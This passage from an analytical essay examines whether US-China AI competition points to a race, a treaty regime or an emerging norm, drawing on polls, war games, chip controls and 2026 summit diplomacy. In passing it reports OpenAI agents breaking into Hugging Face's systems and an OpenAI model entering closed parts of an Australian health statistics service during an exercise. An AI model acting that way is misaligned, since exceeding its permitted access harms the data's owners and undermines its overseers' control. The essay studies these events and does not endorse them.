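An older survey by a conservative polling group, America's New Majority Project, comes closest to testing whether talk of a race changes opinions. The pollsters asked the same people twice whether they preferred policies for developing AI as quickly as possible. About 19% did at first, and 33%, still a minority, did after considering the threat of China becoming the world leader. This fits Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning about race rhetoric. But the survey had no comparison group, so it can't rule out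 that some respondents changed their answers because the questions hinted at what the pollster wanted. A better experiment would randomly assign people to read about a race, about a danger shared with China, or about neither.

Beliefs about which country leads in AI may also matter. In Pew Research Center's survey, 36% thought China was more advanced in AI and 12% thought the United States was, although American companies have the leading models. A public that wrongly believes its country is behind may support a build-up, as Americans did during the supposed missile gap.

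A treaty would also face widespread distrust. In the America's New Majority Project survey, 74% did not trust China's ruling party to comply with an agreement to limit AI, and 4% trusted it a great deal. Institutionalists would say this is why a treaty needs inspectors. The questions about choosing between safety and the lead in AI covered slowing down or accepting stricter rules, but didn't include a slowdown that China had to join and inspectors could check. Leaving out such an option can change the result, as in the Iran study, where the nuclear strike lost its majority when a peace deal was added as an alternative.

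Support for international rules is weakest in China and the United States, the two countries that matter most. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which compared preferences for different features of AI regulation, found that people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international regulation to national, people in China preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference. National rules can be strict, so this does not show that the Chinese public wants an AI race. Across the whole study, people who saw AI as riskier put more weight on safety than on innovation. Explaining the danger might therefore increase support for safety, but it may also be that cautious people both see more risk and want more safety.

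Governments can learn from public opinion what voters would tolerate. Public opinion is also relevant to relative gains and to whether interests can change, but it can't settle whether a decisive advantage is possible or whether inspections would work. It is also uncertain how much the Chinese government or an American president would defer to the public on a question of national security.

### Playing the race in Intelligence Rising

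Role-playing games let people respond to one another, which surveys do not. In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise that began in 2018, teams play the governments of the United States and China and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to develop radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games and almost 200 hours of play between September 2020 and July 2024.

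Races generally emerged in the game. Companies stressed safety when they talked to governments but often neglected it internally, and they usually sided with their own country. Espionage was widespread, and stealing models or algorithms was one of the most common moves. The losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. Some players used force earlier, mostly over Taiwan. Disrupting the chip supply slowed AI but didn't stop it.

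In the games, cooperation was hard but possible. It usually came about when a government took control of its companies or formed partnerships with them. Even after players agreed to slow down and concentrate on safety, they struggled to trust each other and often resorted to deception. Yet the games that ended well almost always involved coordination between competitors. Realists can fairly cite the deception in these games, and institutionalists the good endings.

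The facilitators came to think that a good outcome often requires an agreement that guarantees the autonomy of both democratic and undemocratic governments. In the game described earlier, such a guarantee makes losing less terrible and so weakens the reason to race. But if the winner has a decisive advantage, nobody can make it keep its promise. The guarantee would be much more credible if several teams reached transformative AI at about the same time, as often happened in the facilitators' games.

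The findings come from interviews with three senior facilitators, who described outcomes with words such as "often" and "generally" instead of counting how many games included a race, a treaty or a war. The designers also built the game around a race and wanted it to make players aware of catastrophic risk, so it is unsurprising that players raced and that racing ended badly. The facilitators' observation that China was usually more consistent than the United States in reducing risk mostly reflects how the participants imagined China. The games are more useful for finding moves that strategists might overlook, such as a company reassuring its government while cutting back on safety, than for estimating how likely those moves are.

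### Advising a president after AGI

RAND's exercises involve more people with experience of government. Participants act as the senior members of the US National Security Council, advising the president during a crisis. Girven, a member of the RAND team, counts 52 two-hour exercises across nine scenarios. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that one scenario, about an AI-generated virus, had 119 participants over ten runs, including senior government officials.

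RAND's Two Moonshots scenario, which it ran six times, is the most relevant to the choice between racing and cooperating. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes how participants first learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the scenario, a leading American company then announced that it had crossed a threshold it regarded as AGI and asked the government for help.

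Participants' recommendations depended on what they believed about AI. Those who thought AGI would give the first country to build it a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, even if this meant bypassing usual government procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China. Participants also wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether an advantage would last, because they had no reliable way to tell.

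These discussions are the most direct evidence that beliefs about decisive advantage and shared danger separate the strategies in practice, since people with the same intelligence reports and the same job gave different advice. But the beliefs may not have caused the advice. A participant who already distrusted China might have found a lasting advantage more convincing because it justified a tough response. RAND could test whether the beliefs affect the advice by randomly giving some groups an assessment that any lead would disappear within months, and others an assessment that it would be permanent. The discussions also do not show whether an understanding with China would have held, because participants had only two hours and were advising an American president, with no Chinese government to bargain with over many rounds.

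## Evidence from how governments have handled AI since 2022

Unlike the participants in RAND's exercises, real presidents have had four years to decide what to do about a rival's AI, and the three schools interpret their decisions differently. A sceptical realist regards most of their agreements as cheap talk, game theorists' term for statements that require no sacrifice and bind nobody. An institutionalist may see the first stage of a regime, and a constructivist may see an emerging norm. Any of them can explain a joint statement after the event, so it is more useful to ask what each government gave up by taking a step, and whether anyone could tell if it broke its word.

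### Four years of chip controls

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require licences for selling China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. A few weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had expressed a concern for relative gains more openly than officials usually do. He said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that America needed as large a lead as possible.

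The controls had gaps from the start. Nvidia designed chips for China that fell just inside the limits, including the H800 on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model, and the department had to extend the ban to them a year later. In December 2025 President Trump loosened the controls, agreeing to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip from its previous generation, in return for a quarter of the revenue. Offensive realists would struggle to explain this decision, because a government that cared mainly about its lead would not have given up part of it for revenue.

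Chinese companies then bought few of them. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said this was because China was trying to build its own chips, though he thought it was probably many years behind.

The gap between the two countries' models looks smaller than the gap in chips. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary from a Chinese technology site, cites a Stanford report that put the best American model 39 points ahead of the best Chinese one on a scale based on users' votes, which means the American model would win about 55% of direct comparisons. These figures don't appear to show a decisive advantage, though users' votes are a poor guide to how well a model can hack or do research, and China might have caught up completely without the controls.

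### Declarations from Bletchley to the United Nations

In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. The declaration acknowledged that the most capable AI models could do serious, even catastrophic, harm, but it didn't commit the signatories to anything specific. It led to more summits and to the scientific assessment that became the *International AI Safety Report*. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, one of them Chinese, promised to publish the levels of risk they would consider intolerable and not to develop a model if they could not keep its risk below those levels.

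On 16 November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made this promise in 2022, and by May 2024 American officials were publicly asking China to match it. Neither side gave up much by agreeing, and neither can inspect the other's command system to check compliance.

The American position changed under President Trump. At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. The refusals are limited evidence of how either government viewed catastrophic risk, because the statement hardly mentioned it and the British government complained that the text did too little on national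 security.

In July 2025 the United States and China published rival AI plans three days apart. The American plan, *Winning the Race*, aimed to get allies to use American AI. The Chinese plan called for global governance, and China's premier proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China later offered to host in Shanghai. Realists can easily explain both plans, since the leading state wants freedom to stay ahead and the state behind it wants rules, preferably ones it helps to write. But the American plan also suggested using features on advanced chips to verify their location and catch smugglers, which might please institutionalists because inspectors enforcing a treaty would need the same tool.

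The UN General Assembly created its scientific panel on AI in August 2025, along with a Global Dialogue on AI Governance that was to meet in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. A month later the American science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that his government rejected all attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel has since published its warning about the Hugging Face breach, so it can work without American approval, although it has no power to inspect anyone.

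This record is evidence against the simplest version of the cheap talk reading. If statements had no consequences, the United States could have signed the Paris statement and voted for the panel without changing what it did. China would have had no reason to wait two years before repeating a promise about nuclear weapons. Both governments acted as if their words might later be used against them, or might at least annoy people at home whose support they needed.

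### September 2026

ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026 in protest at what he considered reckless risks. One of the company's leading safety researchers put the chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade at 10%. That month Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown in development, but warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also scaled back his company's development and said that American competitive pressure did not justify recklessness. On 23 September, Anthropic, OpenAI and Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's agents had broken into that summer, briefed the Security Council.

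CNN also reported a more ordinary danger on 18 September, according to Huxiu. In the spring, during the conflict between the United States and Iran, an American military analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship, and the resulting report wrongly said that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the report and stopped the operation. The Pentagon declined to comment. Two days after the story appeared, Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng held eight hours of talks in New York that covered AI. Huxiu suggests from the timing that the story and the talks may be linked, but neither government has connected them.

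These talks were mainly about trade. China's commerce ministry said they included the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials had met about AI in Geneva in May 2024, under Biden, but no second meeting followed. Adding AI to an existing series of trade talks saves the governments from setting up a new one, which is one of the benefits Keohane expected from regimes. It also means a dispute over tariffs could interrupt the talks about AI.

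Chip controls were not on the agenda, according to Huxiu. The Chinese delegation came even though American agencies had accused six Chinese companies on 8 September of using the outputs of American models to copy those models. An institutionalist might have advised trading chips for safety commitments, but neither government seems to have tried this. Keeping the subjects separate may, however, have protected the safety talks from the chip dispute.

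Trump expected little from the summit. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that on 24 September he said he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and that China did too. Xi's opening remarks that day seemed at odds with Trump's claim about China, since he called for AI always to remain under human control.

At the summit, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another round in November, and to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents, which reporters compared to the Cold War hotline. The White House called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". SI is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the name does not mean the two governments are negotiating over superintelligence in the usual sense. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the new term, but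 the Chinese text, quoted alongside the American one in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), kept the old one.

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents the channel was for. A few days later, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because doing so would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. Around the same time, a Chinese spokesperson said China was willing to continue the dialogue.

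### What was agreed in Shenzhen?

*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, drew on conversations with people close to the Chinese negotiators. It suggested that the November round should agree on what counts as a serious risk and on rules for reporting incidents, including which ones to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens to a government that fails to report. It also proposed that more countries take part. Bessent's expectations overlapped with these proposals. In a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command, and to set up a direct channel for warnings.

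A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public account of who would staff the channel, what the governments would have to report or what they should do after a warning. The article also mentions that in June 2026, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered parts of an Australian health statistics service that were closed to the public. If it had entered a Chinese ministry's system instead, it is unclear from what the two governments have published whether Washington would have had to report it, and Chinese officials who discovered it themselves might have taken it for an attack.

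Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. He called this one of the trip's main achievements, according to AsiaOne. If Bessent described the agreement correctly, it goes well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

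The Chinese account is less specific. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it does not mention an agreement about military action. Xi's words are broad enough to include one, but he was making a proposal, whereas Bessent described a promise by both leaders. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC both leaders favoured "minimum guardrails" and had not discussed what that meant. The same day, Trump spoke against strong regulation of AI.

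It is also unclear whether the promised November round took place. Bessent had said in September that it would be in Shenzhen, so officials may have held it alongside the summit, or the governments may count the presidents' own conversation as the round. But neither Xinhua's report of the meeting nor Bessent's account of it on CNBC mentions a separate round. On 24 November, Caixin's commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the round as planned for that month. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced a date, participants or a result. Governments often miss deadlines, so a missed one would not prove much, but an unconfirmed round is weak evidence that a regime is forming.

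The Commerce Department tightened the chip controls with licence rules for advanced chips in overseas data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. It announced the rules on 16 November, and they took effect on 19 November, the day the presidents met. Bessent said that the H200 remained the best chip China could buy and that the military agreement had nothing to do with the competition.

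### What the commitments cost and who can check them

| Step | What it costs | Can others check it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Chip controls since 2022** | Sales for American companies, and computing power for Chinese ones | Partly; smuggling and rented computing are hard to trace |
| **Bletchley Declaration, 2023** | Almost nothing | It contains no specific promise to check |
| **Human control of nuclear use, 2024** | Almost nothing | No |
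| **UN panel and dialogue, 2025** | Little, since neither can bind a state | Yes; the panel publishes its work |
| **Company slowdowns, September 2026** | Revenue and market position, if the companies carry them out | Hardly, without access to the companies |
| **Incident channel, September 2026** | Nothing yet; embarrassment and some secrets once governments use it | Only if a rival discovers an incident that nobody reported |
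| **Humans in major military action, November 2026** | Perhaps some speed in combat | No |

Governments have accepted sacrifices for measures that help them compete, but have promised restraint mostly where it required them to give up little. Realists can reasonably treat this as significant support for their view. Defensive realists can still see value in the incident channel, though, because even a state concerned only with itself has reason to want to find out quickly when a strange intrusion was an accident, and to be believed when it causes one.

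The military agreement may provide less protection than it seems to. As Bessent described it, a human has to be involved, but many humans were involved in the case of the Chinese cargo ship, and they still launched the aircraft. A senior analyst's doubts prevented a boarding, but the agreement does not require anyone to question a decision or ensure that they have time to act on their doubts. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

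None of the governments' promises would slow a project to build superintelligence. Bessent's plan to compare methods of pre-release testing comes closest. Gilad Abiri, who wrote the Caixin commentary, argues that an incident-reporting channel helps only after something has gone wrong, so governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. He thinks an idea that has become American policy makes that harder.

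### Companies that slowed down before their governments did

In the example of A and B, the engineers warn their government and the government decides whether to slow down. In the United States, the real counterpart of State A, companies and the president disagreed about whether to do so. In September 2026, two American companies announced that they would slow down while President Trump was saying there was no need to. Trump rejected cooperation with Xi to protect American AI companies, even though the heads of two of the largest were asking for more caution.

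Realists could answer that the companies were still reacting to rivalry between states. Amodei named Chinese competition as a danger of slowing down, and he might have gone further without it. This is a reasonable defence of realism's account of the pressure on companies, but realism explains their response less well. Both companies announced restraint without any promise from China, which A supposedly cannot risk doing.

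The administration let two of the country's leading developers slow down, which it would probably not have done if it were sure that a few months' lead would be decisive. It may believe in a decisive advantage less firmly than it claims in speeches, or it may have thought the slowdowns were too small to matter. The second explanation is possible because a company can slow its most dangerous work and still release models it has already trained. Outsiders can't tell how much either company slowed down, so the announcements are better evidence that executives are worried, or want to appear worried, than that development slowed.

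The companies have also campaigned and advised governments, roughly as Haas's theory of expert influence would predict. They briefed the Security Council, and Altman dined at the White House during the summit. In the same week, OpenAI called for secure channels through which governments and operators of critical infrastructure could share information about threats, and the summit then created a channel between two governments. OpenAI was probably supporting an idea that officials already had, because Bessent had been working on the channel in New York the weekend before.

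The slowdowns both help and complicate a strategy built on treaties. Governments may find it easier to limit companies that have asked for limits. But they would also have to reach agreements that bind firms, including those that never slowed down, and a promise between presidents does not do that by itself.

### Where the three readings part

The chip rule of 19 November is consistent with all three theories, although it is often cited as proof that the talks were empty. Realists expected it. An institutionalist can say that a channel for incidents was never meant to cover chips, and the United States and the Soviet Union also kept building missiles after they set up a hotline. A constructivist can say that the norm of human control does not forbid one country to deny hardware to another.

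A serious incident that only one government knows about would be a much better test. Suppose an American company loses control of a system for two days and China doesn't notice. If the channel is cheap talk, Washington will stay silent or report only what Beijing is about to find out anyway. If a regime is forming, Washington will report the incident under rules both sides have agreed on, because it wants China to give it the same warning next time. The norm reading's clearest prediction is that if Washington stays silent and China finds out, American officials will make excuses and other governments will treat the silence as misconduct.

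The readings also differ on what should happen when relations worsen. Cheap talk should stop, since there is no longer anything to gain from sounding friendly, while meetings under a regime should continue, perhaps at a lower level. The little evidence so far fits a regime better. The talks on 20 September went ahead despite the accusations of 8 September, and the meeting in Shenzhen went ahead despite the new chip rule. But both governments wanted a trade deal that autumn, which would have kept them talking anyway.

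So far, the evidence for the norm reading is strongest on weapons. The principle of human control survived the change from a president who liked joint statements to one who often refuses them, and according to Bessent it now covers more than nuclear weapons. This evidence would be stronger if China had confirmed the wider version. The two governments have not turned any comparable principle into a rule for civilian AI, where loss of control seems most likely to start.

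Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. According to AsiaOne, the unfinished business there is likely to be tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce. On AI, the useful evidence would be specific details, such as a named office at each end of the incident channel, a definition of a serious incident, a date for the next round, or a Chinese text that repeats what Bessent said about military action. Another joint call for human control would fit all three readings equally well.
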